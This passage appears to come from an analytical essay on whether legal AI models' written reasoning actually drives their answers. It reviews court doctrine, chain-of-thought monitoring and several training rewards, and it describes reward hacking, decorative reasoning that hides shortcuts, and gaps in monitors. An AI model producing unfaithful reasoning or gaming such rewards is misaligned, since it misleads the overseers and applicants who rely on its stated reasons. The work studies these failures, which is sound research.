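The Court also explained why *Gowran* did not apply. Sending a correct decision back to a lower court is wasteful if the appeal court can supply the right ground itself, but a court has no authority to make a policy judgment that Congress has entrusted to an agency. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds Congress did not state, so the strict rule for agencies is the exception.

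*Chenery* shows that results are not all that matters in law, but it does not require an agency's stated grounds to have caused its decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he reached an order on livestock-market rates, including how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, just as a judge would not be. Courts normally ask whether an agency's stated grounds support its order, not whether those grounds led the official to the decision. A decorative chain of reasoning can therefore satisfy *Chenery* if it is legally valid and the agency gives it when it decides.

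Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, complained that the Commission could satisfy the U.S. Supreme Court by using more words. He was largely right. When the case returned in 1947, the Court upheld the same result after the Commission had recast its rationale.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) came closer to requiring real reasons in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, and the only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had been determined to add the question since taking office, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and it did not hold the decision substantively invalid. It sent the matter back to the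 agency because the stated reason seemed contrived.

Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point, described the majority as holding that the stated rationale "did not factor at all" into the decision, which is nearly a definition of decorative reasoning. He objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action on that basis alone. The majority called the circumstances unusual, so the case gives only limited support to a requirement that stated reasons influence the decision.

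Courts avoid examining motives largely because doing so intrudes on another branch of government or threatens the independence of judges. Neither concern applies when a tester cuts or replaces a language model's reasoning, so the courts' restraint is a poor argument against such tests.

### Checking the next case

Another reply is that a lawyer who approves a decorative chain of reasoning has checked something that did not produce the answer. This may do no harm in the case in front of her, because if the chain states the right rule and applies it to all the relevant facts, it shows that the answer is correct however the model reached it.

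The harm comes when she draws conclusions about cases she hasn't read. Suppose she reads 50 of a model's arguments about falls in shops, finds them all sound, and decides to read only one in ten from then on. If the model's answers depend on its chains of reasoning, she has seen the method behind its next answer succeed 50 times. But if the model uses the fall-and-complaint shortcut, she has learned only that it writes well about hearsay and that the shortcut works on ordinary cases. If the shortcut fails in one case in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that her 50 cases included no failures, and a 90% chance that she will not read the next failure.

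Pointing to legal validity does not answer this reply, because all 50 chains were valid. The lawyer needs evidence about whatever produces the answers. If the chain is causally important, the lawyer can look for that evidence there. Paired cases provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chain, but only where someone has written them for the rule in question. For other rules, reviewers have only the chains, and a sound chain is informative about the next case only if the model uses what it writes.

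### Contesting a decision

The last reply concerns the losing party, and even *Gowran* offers some support for it. The facts that can help a taxpayer depend on the ground he has to answer. After accepting the government's new ground, the Court let Gowran ask the lower court for a chance to prove additional facts.

The hospital-visit benefit from the 1993 experiment shows what goes wrong when a model's stated reason had no effect on its decision. Suppose a model refuses a claim, giving as its reason that the applicant lives 60 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient, according to her file, and the limit is 50. She proves that the distance is 40 miles. The decision should now change if it depended on the distance, but if it depended on something irrelevant in her file, the model refuses again and writes a different reason. In that case, the first chain of reasoning was legally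 valid, since it stated the right rule and applied it correctly to the recorded facts, but it led her to correct a fact that had made no difference to the decision.

The applicant needs a reason whose correction would have changed the result. Of the four properties, causal importance comes closest to this, but the two can differ. A model's answer may depend on a sentence about distance that it wrote only because of some other fact. A redundant chain of reasoning may also accurately report a decision the model had already made based on distance. The applicant can't tell these cases apart by reading, but a tester can at least correct the stated fact in the file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

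A challenge is one of the main ways to find out whether a refusal was right, and an applicant who directs hers at an irrelevant reason may never find the real error. This weakens the objection that she has lost nothing if the refusal was right anyway.

An office could also copy *Chenery* and cancel any refusal whose stated ground fails. The stated reasons would then matter under the office's rules, even if they hadn't influenced the model's answer. The weakness, as Justice Black recognized, is that the decision-maker can replace a failed justification with a new one. A model can do this in seconds, and the applicant would have to refute each one in turn.

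### What an incomplete chain can reveal

Some readers of a reasoning chain are overseers looking for signs that a model is cheating or using information it shouldn't, rather than deciding whether to accept its answer. A chain can help them even if it is incomplete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not feasibly have answered otherwise. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that leaving out a hint does not by itself make a chain unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate cleanly into a step-by-step account.

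A decorative chain does not meet METR's condition, because the model did not need it. A model can connect a fall and a complaint with "not hearsay" without writing any steps, so METR's finding gives no reason to expect that shortcut to appear in the text. An overseer who finds a suspicious sentence has a reason to investigate, but finding none is little evidence that the model did not use a shortcut.

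Researchers do not always keep to this limit. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. It counted one such paper among four on AI for law, too small a sample to support conclusions about the field. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

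### Four uses of a legal model

How much of this matters depends on what people do with the model's output. The table applies the replies to four common uses.

| Use | Correct answer | Legal validity | Sufficiency | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a large set of documents | yes, within a measured error rate | no | no | no |
| Drafting an argument for a known position | the lawyer supplies it | yes | yes | no |
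| Advising a client | yes | yes | yes | only if nobody checks each answer and no paired cases exist |
| Deciding a claim | yes | yes | yes | yes |

**Sorting documents.** Suppose the shop's lawyers have 200,000 emails and want those that mention wet floors. A model keeps 10,000 and discards the rest. The lawyers read a random 1,000 of the discarded emails and find two that it should have kept, which suggests that it missed about 380. With only two errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,400, so they may want to read more. The estimate is sound even if the model used a shortcut, because the sample comes from the emails the model sorted. A new collection would need a new sample. This check doesn't use the reasoning chains, so if the model sorts equally well without them, the firm can save the cost of producing them.

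**Drafting an argument.** Hutcheson wrote that a judge follows a hunch wherever it leads, while a lawyer has already chosen a conclusion and wants only the hunches that lead to it. A model that drafts for a lawyer also starts from the conclusion, so its argument is not supposed to affect the answer. The draft still has to state the law correctly, and a judge should be able to follow it to its conclusion without reading anything else. Opposing lawyers can't both apply the rule correctly to the same facts, so a draft counts as valid here if it uses the right rule and applies it in a way a court could accept. The lawyer should not treat a persuasive draft as evidence that her side is right, since the model might have written an equally persuasive one for the other side.

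**Advising a client.** The shop's owner may ask what would happen if the manager had never heard the customer's remark. She can work that out if the advice explains that the remark matters as a warning to the manager, but not if it says only "not hearsay." So advice needs valid reasons the client can follow as well as the right answer. If a lawyer checks each argument against the file and the law, including facts and exceptions the model left out, the advice can be reliable even if the model's reasoning was decorative. If the advice goes straight to the client, or the lawyer reads only a sample, someone first needs to test what the answers depend on.

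When an office decides a claim, the applicant needs reasons she can use to challenge the result, and the office has to stand behind them as its own. It is not enough for those reasons to drive the model's answer, since a model can faithfully follow a false rule. A right of appeal does not fully replace sound reasons. An appeal court may find the correct ground itself, as in *Gowran*, but only for people who appeal.

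An office that can't establish all four properties could limit the model to drafting and have an official decide each claim from the file. That works only if the official actually decides, because one who signs nearly every draft without opening the file has left the decision to the model.

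## Rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely

Rewarding only the answer does not reliably produce a model whose answers depend on its reasoning, which is what an office that decides claims needs. A developer can instead reward a right answer more when the reasoning made it more likely. Researchers call this increase in likelihood "information gain". Dai and colleagues built Legal∆, a training method for Chinese law, around it. They released the method in August 2025 and later revised it.

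### Scoring one answer twice

During training, the model writes a chain r and an answer a to a question q. The training program then has the same model score that answer in two settings, once after the question and the chain, and once after a prompt that asks for the answer immediately. The score is a logit, the raw number a model computes for each possible next token before it converts those numbers into probabilities. If the answer has several tokens, the program averages their logits. The difference between the two scores is

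$$\Delta Q(r) = \operatorname{logit}_\theta(a \mid q, r) - \operatorname{logit}_\theta(a \mid q)$$

where θ stands for the model's current parameters. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this difference into a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer. The full reward adds a component for using the required format:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{legal}} \times \sigma(T \cdot \Delta Q)$$

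T controls how sharply the multiplier responds to ΔQ, and Dai and colleagues set it to 0.2. With that setting, a ΔQ of 5 gives a multiplier of 0.73, a ΔQ of 0 gives 0.50, and a ΔQ of −5 gives 0.27. A right answer therefore still earns half of the correctness reward when the chain did not change its likelihood, while a completely wrong answer earns none, however strongly the chain supported it.

The formula scores the model's own answer, but the text describes ΔQ as a gain in confidence in the correct answer. The two are the same when the model's answer is exactly right, but they can differ on tasks where R_legal gives partial credit, such as naming several criminal charges.

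Dai and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. Each model first learned to imitate 450 legal reasoning chains, with answers, written by DeepSeek-R1. It then trained with GRPO on 6,981 questions, writing six responses to each. There are about 1,400 questions for each of five tasks: naming the statutory articles that apply, naming the charge, setting the sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about a case, and calculating an amount of money.

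### When all six answers are right

The extra term helps most when all responses to a question get the same outcome reward. Suppose all six responses are right, but three chains have a ΔQ of 5 and the other three have a ΔQ of 0. The table shows the GRPO advantages for this group and for a mixed one. The format reward is the same for every response, so it cancels out.

| Group of six | Kind of response | Outcome-only advantage | Legal∆ advantage |
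|---|---|---|---|
| All right | three with helpful chains | 0 | +1 |
| | three with idle chains | 0 | −1 |
| Four right | two right, helpful chains | +0.71 | +1.05 |
| | two right, idle chains | +0.71 | +0.29 |
| | two wrong | −1.41 | −1.34 |

In the group with both right and wrong answers, training still reinforces a right answer whose reasoning did not drive it, but less than before. In the group where every answer is right, training makes such responses less likely.

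In a small group, it's often impossible to tell from the answers alone which chains help. If three chains lead to the right answer 99% of the time and the other three 90% of the time, all six answers will be right in about 71% of groups. Information gain measures the difference in probability directly, so it gives a signal even when all six answers are right.

However, rewarding information gain can't make the answer depend on the reasoning if it doesn't already do so to some degree. If the model would give the same answer with the same confidence after any chain, ΔQ is equal for every response and all the advantages are again zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the difference hardly matters when every answer is right. Three chains with a ΔQ of 0.2 and three with a ΔQ of 0 have multipliers of 0.51 and 0.50, but their advantages are still +1 and −1. Such small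 differences may be noise, which would cancel out over many groups, or they may depend on a feature of the text unrelated to law.

### What ΔQ measures

A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus log Z, where Z is the sum of e^logit over all possible tokens. Dai and colleagues use this to split ΔQ into two terms:

$$\Delta Q(r) = \log\frac{p(a \mid q, r)}{p(a \mid q)} + \log\frac{Z_{q,r}}{Z_q}$$

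The first term is the pointwise mutual information between the chain and the answer. It is positive if the chain made the answer more probable and zero if the probability didn't change. If a chain raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 100%, this term is log 2, or 0.69, and would give a multiplier of only 0.53. The term can reach 5 only if the model gave the answer a probability below 0.7% without the chain. On questions with two or four options, multipliers near 0.73 would therefore have to come mostly from the second term.

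Dai and colleagues describe that second term as a measure of overall confidence, which is positive when the chain has concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer outputs. But Z depends on the general level of the logits as well as on how concentrated they are. An invented example with only two possible outputs, "not hearsay" and "hearsay", shows the problem.

| | Logit for "not hearsay" | Logit for "hearsay" | Probability of "not hearsay" | ΔQ | Multiplier |
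|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 12 | 11 | 73% | | |
| Chain that raises both logits | 17 | 16 | 73% | 5 | 0.73 |
| Chain that lowers the wrong one | 12 | 7 | 99% | 0 | 0.50 |

The chain that changed no probability earns the larger reward, and the chain that made the answer nearly certain earns the same as one that had no effect. Dai and colleagues argue that the second term does not matter within a GRPO group because the normalizing constant is the same for all responses to a question. That is true of Z_q, but Z_{q,r} depends on the chain, so it can differ between responses.

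They justify using logits with a proof that logits are equivalent to Q-values, which in reinforcement learning are the expected rewards of actions. But the proof does not support comparing logits across two different prompts, as ΔQ does. Adding the same constant to the logits of every possible answer after a given prompt leaves the proof's objective unchanged, so the objective does not determine their overall level. A developer can avoid this problem by dropping the second term and using only the change in log-probability.

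A smaller problem is that averaging over tokens can understate a change in a single token that determines a legal answer. *RLPR* (2025) rewards the average probability of the reference answer's tokens after the chain, rather than the product, because the product is too sensitive to one unlikely token. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but adds only about 0.01 to the average of three tokens. If "not" and "hearsay" are one token each, a chain that raises the logit of "not" by 5 and leaves that of "hearsay" unchanged has a ΔQ of only 2.5.

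### What the legal results support

Legal∆ raised the untrained models' average scores on the five training tasks from 52.65 to 64.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 64.18 to 72.19 for the 14-billion-parameter model. On professional and academic exams outside the training tasks, the larger model's score rose from 80.98 to 82.86. These gains combine the effects of the distilled examples, GRPO and information gain. To isolate the effect of information gain, Dai and colleagues trained versions without it. The table gives their results for the 14-billion-parameter model, with F1 scores for the first two tasks and accuracy for the others.

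| Task | Without information gain | With information gain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory articles | 85.09 | 85.56 | +0.47 |
| Charges | 61.69 | 62.79 | +1.10 |
| Sentencing | 56.20 | 67.10 | +10.90 |
| Case analysis | 69.60 | 72.40 | +2.80 |
| Amount calculation | 79.80 | 79.40 | −0.40 |
| Average | 70.48 | 73.45 | +2.97 |

Sentencing accounts for nearly three-quarters of the rise, and the other four tasks gained about one point on average. The sentencing test has 1,000 cases, so the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain the 10.9-point gain there. But each version has only one result, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. Sentencing scores also changed a lot when other parts of the method were altered. Without the distilled examples, the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 57.3 on sentencing, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1,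 up from 64.8 with them.

The sentencing reward is also unusual. It gives partial credit of exp(−|log(predicted) − log(true)|/36), so a ten-year sentence still earns about 0.94 when the correct sentence is one year. With a ΔQ of 5, that badly wrong sentence would receive 0.69, more than the 0.50 for the exact sentence with an idle chain. If the program scores the correct sentence, as the text suggests, ΔQ could provide the strong accuracy signal that the formula lacks. Either way, the gain on sentencing is weak evidence about what information gain would do for a question such as hearsay, where the answer is either right or wrong.

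Results from the 7-billion-parameter model provide some support on other tasks. With information gain, its average rose from 68.18 to 71.41. Its score for charges improved most, from 62.07 to 68.53, while its score for statutory articles fell by 1.7 points. Both model sizes gained about three points on average, which makes a modest benefit plausible, although the gains came from different tasks. Removing GRPO altogether lowered the average by more, 5.9 points in the larger model and 9.4 in the smaller one, which does not fit the claim by Dai and colleagues that information gain contributes the most of any component.

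They also report that the trained model became more confident. Its average logits rose further with information gain than without it, whether it reasoned first or answered directly. The reward increases with the logit after the chain, so a rise there mainly confirms that training raised what it rewarded. Higher logits also don't necessarily mean higher probabilities, as the example above shows.

A more useful test measured the perplexity of the true answer when a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was given the question and the chain. Perplexity falls towards 1 as a model becomes more certain of a text. It was lower with chains from the version trained with information gain, and the differences were statistically significant, so those chains helped the second model predict the answer. That version's responses were also about 12% shorter.

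But a chain can make the right answer more likely just by naming it. In Dai and colleagues' example response to a question on cross-border lawsuits, the chain ends by confirming option C just before the model answers C. A more accurate model will name the right option more often, which lowers perplexity even if its arguments are no better. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies how chains written by one model help another, addresses this problem by finding where a chain first states the correct answer. It matches numbers automatically in mathematics and uses a language model where the answer may appear as an option or a paraphrase. Repeating the perplexity test on legal chains cut before that point would show whether the legal argument helps without its conclusion.

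Dai and colleagues report no test that cuts, corrupts or replaces the trained model's own chain, so they give no scores comparable to Yu and colleagues' CIR and SR. They also don't compare the trained model's accuracy with and without its chain. Their results support the claim that training with information gain can produce somewhat more accurate legal answers, but leave open whether those answers depend more on the written reasoning.

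### Information gain outside law

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a study from October 2025, applied a similar reward to ordinary text, before any training on questions with known answers. The method picks a random token in a document, has the model write a thought c before predicting it, and compares the prediction with one made without a thought:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{context}, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid \text{context})$$

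Here x is the actual next token, and p̄ is the prediction of a baseline model whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the main model's. After each training step, each baseline parameter becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. The reward uses log-probabilities, so raising every logit by the same amount doesn't increase it. The reward is not multiplied by a correctness reward, because x always comes from the document.

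RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.32 to 36.03, compared with 30.85 after ordinary training on the same number of input tokens. The advantage was smaller after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when the average was 42.51 with RLP and 39.34 without it. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed from 18.5 points to 2.8. None of the tests measured whether altering the thought changed the answer, and none of the training targeted law.

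Hatamizadeh and colleagues present the baseline as a guard against reward hacking, but it has no effect on which thoughts training favors. The method compares thoughts written for the same token, as GRPO does with responses to one question. They all share one baseline score, which cancels when the method subtracts the group's average reward:

$$r(c_i) - \bar r = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{context}, c_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{context}, c_j)$$

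The study tested four rates of updating the baseline. The average score was highest at the chosen rate, at 39.54, and ranged from 38.82 to 39.21 at the others. The rate can't affect training in the algorithm as printed, so these differences probably come from chance variation between runs.

The direct score in Legal∆ has almost as little influence. If a question has one right answer, every right response to it has the same direct score. Because the sigmoid preserves order, subtracting that score changes only how far apart these responses' rewards are, not their ranking. Training therefore favors the chains after which the right answer scores highest, as it would without the subtraction.

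Experiments that reward the likelihood of the answer without subtracting anything are therefore relevant too. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. When the Qwen model always picked its most probable next token, it solved 56.8% of problems on the MATH benchmark after training with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward, compared with 55.9% after training with an outcome-only reward. When it sampled its responses at random from its probabilities, it solved only 44.2% with the log-probability reward, compared with 55.4% with the outcome-only reward.

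The same reward nearly eliminated the reasoning on mathematical proofs, where the reference answer is long. The Qwen model's chains shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, the length recorded for a model trained to answer without a chain, and it predicted the proofs no better than that model did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that at the start of training, longer chains went with a lower probability of the right answer, which would have pushed the model towards short ones. Penalizing short chains kept the chains long but lowered performance. The researchers have no complete explanation, but they suggest that a model may reason internally as it writes a long answer.

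Legal∆'s answers are short, such as a charge or an option letter, so its reasoning chains are less likely to disappear. Using whole judicial opinions as reference answers would be much closer to the setup in the proof experiments, and might train a model to write the opinion without reasoning first.

### Earning the reward without legal reasoning

A model can raise ΔQ by stating its answer early in the chain. It might reach "not hearsay" from the facts by a shortcut, write "This is not hearsay" as its first sentence, and copy it into its final answer. Copying is easy, so after the chain the model is nearly certain to give that answer, even if the chain contains no legal rule. If the shortcut is right 70% of the time, 70% of these chains will earn the higher reward.

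A trainer could remove statements of the conclusion before computing the score after the chain, so that only the rule and the facts could raise it. The method for locating answers in *Reasoning that Travels* could help, but that study used it to analyze chains, not to reward them. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) included a penalty for leaked answers in a reward. It trained a model to rewrite questions for a second model to solve, and penalized rewrites that made the correct answer too predictable to a judge model. Applied to a whole legal chain, that penalty would work against information gain, because a good argument also makes the right answer more predictable, so the penalty would have to target the stated conclusion. Neither remedy appears to have been tested on legal reasoning.

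The 450 examples in the first stage need similar care. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of mathematical chains. All the chains ended in right answers, but the writer of one set had seen the answers in advance. The copy trained on that set scored an average of 16.2 percentage points lower on a mathematics test over three runs. A developer who copies Legal∆'s first stage should therefore have the teacher model write each chain before seeing the answer, and discard the chains that reach a wrong answer.

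ΔQ also rises if the model gets worse at answering directly. Legal∆ computes both scores with the model in training, so nothing keeps the direct score from falling. GRPO gives the model little incentive to lower it, since all the right responses to a question have the same direct score. The score could still fall as a side effect, because a model that always practices reasoning first may lose some ability to answer directly. The average ΔQ would then rise without any improvement in the reasoning. Dai and colleagues report that direct logits increased, which is mild evidence against this, though the doubts about what logits measure apply here too.

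The remedy is to compute the direct score with a frozen copy of the model or a separate one, and to report the trained model's direct accuracy alongside it. RLP's slowly updated baseline is a version of this, but RLP's results can't show that the remedy works, because the baseline cancels. *Dr. Free* (2026) uses a separate model for scoring. It trains a model to write search questions and rewards each question according to how much more likely its answer is with the full evidence than with the most helpful shortcut. The baselines don't cancel here because they differ between questions. Another untested idea is for legal developers to use the same measure to choose training questions, keeping those whose answers become much more likely with the rule and all the facts than with only the fall and the complaint.

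A persuasive but invalid argument is harder to exclude. For example, the false rule that only written statements can be hearsay gives the right answer in the first version of the wet-floor case. If a model treats the rule as valid, a chain that states it raises the probability of "not hearsay" and receives as much reward as a correct statement of Rule 801 would. Rewarding information gain can also reinforce the error by making the model rely more on what it wrote.

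Paired cases would expose this rule, which fails in the second version. A trainer could withhold the reward unless the model answers both versions correctly, and then use ΔQ to compare the chains that qualify. No published experiment seems to have combined paired cases with ΔQ. Any given pair would miss some false rules, so the trainer might also have a second model grade the law in the chain. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to write steps that looked sound to a grader but had no connection to the final answer.

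Multiplying a legal grade by the information-gain term would lower the reward for steps disconnected from the answer. If the two were added instead, a model could make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. The grade must reflect the law itself, since Sahoo and Shenk found in *Better Call Reward* that a model rewarded for citations, legal jargon and length mostly stopped giving answers.

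## Demonstrations and added rewards that make the answer depend on the reasoning

If none of a model's reasoning chains affects its answer, a reward for information gain has nothing to reinforce, so the developer first has to show the model examples of chains that do affect it. Other rewards score a chain's influence directly, or compare the model's answers under different conditions. Nearly all the experiments with these methods used puzzles, safety policies or images, but one included legal multiple-choice questions.

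### Worked solutions before outcome-only training

Yu and colleagues picked eight of their puzzle tasks on which outcome-only training had left CIR and SR, their scores for causal importance and sufficiency, close to zero. The tasks included number-grid transformations, small sudokus and Go problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, as if teaching a student. The researchers trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions and then trained it on outcomes alone, as before.

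The model imitated only the reasoning text, not the answer field after it, because Yu and colleagues wanted to teach a way of reasoning about the task rather than the task itself. Worked solutions often compute the answer, so the model will still have seen many answers, but as the product of written steps.

The table shows approximate scores at the end of the outcome-only stage.

| Demonstrations | CIR | SR |
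|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped at about 0.3 without demonstrations and reached 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets.

During the outcome-only stage, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 without demonstrations but rose with them, under the same reward. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a reward for the answer shapes the chain only if some chains lead to right answers more often than others.

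A few demonstrations could matter so much because they make useful chains more common. Suppose a model writes a useful chain once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight responses then has a 0.8% chance of containing one, so training almost never has anything useful to reinforce. If demonstrations raise the rate to one in ten, the chance is 57%. Models that can't yet produce a useful chain may therefore need examples more than a better reward. Changing the update rule did not help either when Yu and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, on five tasks, and the chains stayed just as uninformative.

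The accuracy gain may also have come from knowledge in the solutions, which a stronger model produced. For example, a model can learn how to mirror a grid from a worked solution. Yu and colleagues had no control that supplied the same knowledge while discouraging dependence on the reasoning, such as the same solutions with the answer placed first. The rise in CIR is therefore better evidence than the rise in accuracy that demonstrations strengthened the link between reasoning and answer.

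Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment in law. The first stage of Legal∆ comes closest, but its examples include the answers. A lawyer could write 64 model arguments about hearsay in a few weeks. But each puzzle task has one kind of problem, and a legal model may need separate demonstrations for every rule it applies.

### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link without expert examples, by adding one of their scores to the reward for a right answer:

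$$R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Computing either score for every response in training takes a lot of computation. For CIR, the researchers cut each chain at every tenth of its length instead of at every token. For SR, which needs two calls to GPT-4o mini per response, they sampled four responses per question instead of eight. Results were best with α and β set to 1.

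Each added reward raised the score it was based on, and generally raised the other score too. The rise in the other score is more informative, because a model trained on CIR should get a higher CIR even if it has only found a trick that exploits cut chains, and such a trick would not obviously help a second model recover the answer.

Training with the added rewards reached about the same final accuracy as outcome-only training. Yu and colleagues found the same result for CIR in three more training runs at a β of 0.8, although outcome-only training improved faster at the start. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs for SR. Unlike the added rewards, demonstrations raised accuracy, which makes sense if the demonstrations carried knowledge about the task.

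Sample chains from the trained models are more specific than before, but some of the steps are nonsense. One puzzle asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists of about twenty entries with numbers such as 992 and 210, shows no calculation, and gives 557 as the answer. A model trained with the SR reward calculates that two patterns would each take ten swaps, then gives −1 as the answer because they tie. In law, a trainer would still need to check separately that the rule is correct and correctly applied.

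The CIR reward has a further problem on legal questions with two possible answers. As the earlier ten-cut example showed, a chain scores higher if it first makes the model favor the wrong answer than if it leaves the model undecided. The added reward would therefore favor an argument that spends most of its length on the losing side. A trainer could remove the gain from leaning the wrong way by counting any probability below 0.5 as 0.5, but this remedy appears to be untested.

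The SR reward has a different weakness. When α is 1, a wrong answer after clear reasoning gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer after vague reasoning. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them, as Legal∆ does with correctness and information gain, would give the wrong answer a reward of 0.

### Restated questions and tasks the model can't do

A model could also earn the SR reward by copying the question into its chain, because the verifier could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues therefore built a stricter score, SR−, which is computed after removing both the answer and any paraphrases of the question from the chain. They used it to check the trained models, not as a reward. SR− also rose during training with the added rewards, so copied questions do not explain all of the improvement.

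SR− would need changes before anyone used it on legal arguments, which have to restate facts. In the wet-floor case, the sentence "The lawyer offers the remark to show that the manager had a warning" paraphrases part of the question, but it is also the decisive step in applying the rule. Deleting it would leave a statement of the law with no facts to apply it to. A legal version should remove a bare copy of the facts but keep any fact that the chain ties to a condition of the rule.

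On tasks where the model starts with almost no right answers, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy because, Yu and colleagues explain, they carry no information about how to solve the task. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a question, all wrong, and one has an SR of 1 while the others have 0. The outcome reward is 0 for all four, so SR alone decides the advantages, which are +1.73 for the clear wrong argument and −0.58 for each vague one. Training then makes the model better at arguing clearly for wrong answers. Yu and colleagues point out that this can still keep the chains from shrinking to generalities, but that benefit doesn't justify making a legal model more convincing when it is wrong. Demonstrations should therefore come first when the model starts with almost no right answers.

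### Comparing two verdicts

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the bank Capital One that screens messages sent to an AI system. The model receives a message and a list of written policies, and decides for each policy whether the message complies. The task resembles a legal question because the model must apply a stated rule to given facts. In its adaptive mode, the model first predicts whether a policy is hard to apply, and writes out reasoning only if it predicts that it is.

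Whenever the model chooses to reason during training, the program also samples a verdict without reasoning on the same message and policy. The reward depends on both verdicts.

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | +1.5 |
| right | right, on a hard pair | +1.0 |
| right | right, on an easy pair | +0.8 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.75 |
| wrong | right | −1.25 |

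The researchers assigned the labels "hard" and "easy" based on how often three other models agreed on the verdict. The full reward also covers format and the decision whether to reason.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the grade multiplies the reward for a right verdict by between 0.5 and 1.5. If the model being trained would have been right without the reasoning, the multiplier can't exceed 1, so good but unnecessary reasoning earns no extra reward. A low grade increases the penalty for a wrong verdict, but a high grade doesn't reduce it.

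On the wet-floor question, this design would give +1.5 to a model that answers "hearsay" without reasoning and "not hearsay" with it. Reasoning based on the false rule that only written statements can be hearsay would get the same reward, since it also changes a wrong verdict to a right one. A grader who spotted the false rule and scored the reasoning 1 would reduce the reward to 0.75.

The comparison has more effect on whether the model reasons than on how it reasons. The verdict without reasoning has the same chance of being right for every response to a given question. Correct verdicts with reasoning therefore receive the same reward on average before grading, whether or not the reasoning determined the verdict. The comparison does affect the choice between reasoning and skipping it, because a correct verdict without reasoning receives 1.0, while unnecessary reasoning on an easy pair receives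 at most 0.8.

The ablations support this. On policies from categories held out of training, the full method reached an F1 score of 80.0% and wrote reasoning for 37% of the policies. With the grader but no comparison, the model soon wrote reasoning for nearly all of them and also scored about 80%, so the comparison greatly reduced the amount of writing without making the verdicts more accurate. With the comparison but no grader, the model wrote reasoning for 25% and scored 78.1%.

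Kazemi Rad and colleagues also report how often reasoning fixed a wrong verdict and how often it broke a right one. At the end of training, these rates were about 23% and 17% for a model built on Gemma, and 20% and 18% for one built on Nemotron. Many of these changes may be due to chance. If a model is right 70% of the time with or without reasoning, and the two verdicts are sampled independently, reasoning will appear to fix a verdict 21% of the time and break one 21% of the time. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that reasoning helped, and it was about 6 points for the Gemma model and 2 for the Nemotron model.

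The study did not cut or corrupt any reasoning chains, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts depended on their content. The design could suit sorting documents, where unnecessary reasoning is a drawback. An office that decides claims has to give reasons even in easy cases, but the reward would encourage the model to leave them out.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

The applicant in the hospital-visit example needed to know whether correcting the distance would change the decision. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn a similar question into a reward. A second language model, called the simulator, reads the original question, the chain and the answer. It then predicts how the first model will answer an altered question. The chain passes if the prediction is right:

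$$F = \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\right]$$

Here x_o, r_o and y_o are the original question, chain and answer, x_c is the altered question, y_c is the model's actual answer to x_c, and g is the simulator's prediction. The table applies this to the wet-floor case. The model answers the first version, and the simulator predicts its answer to the second, where the lawyer wants to prove that the floor was wet.

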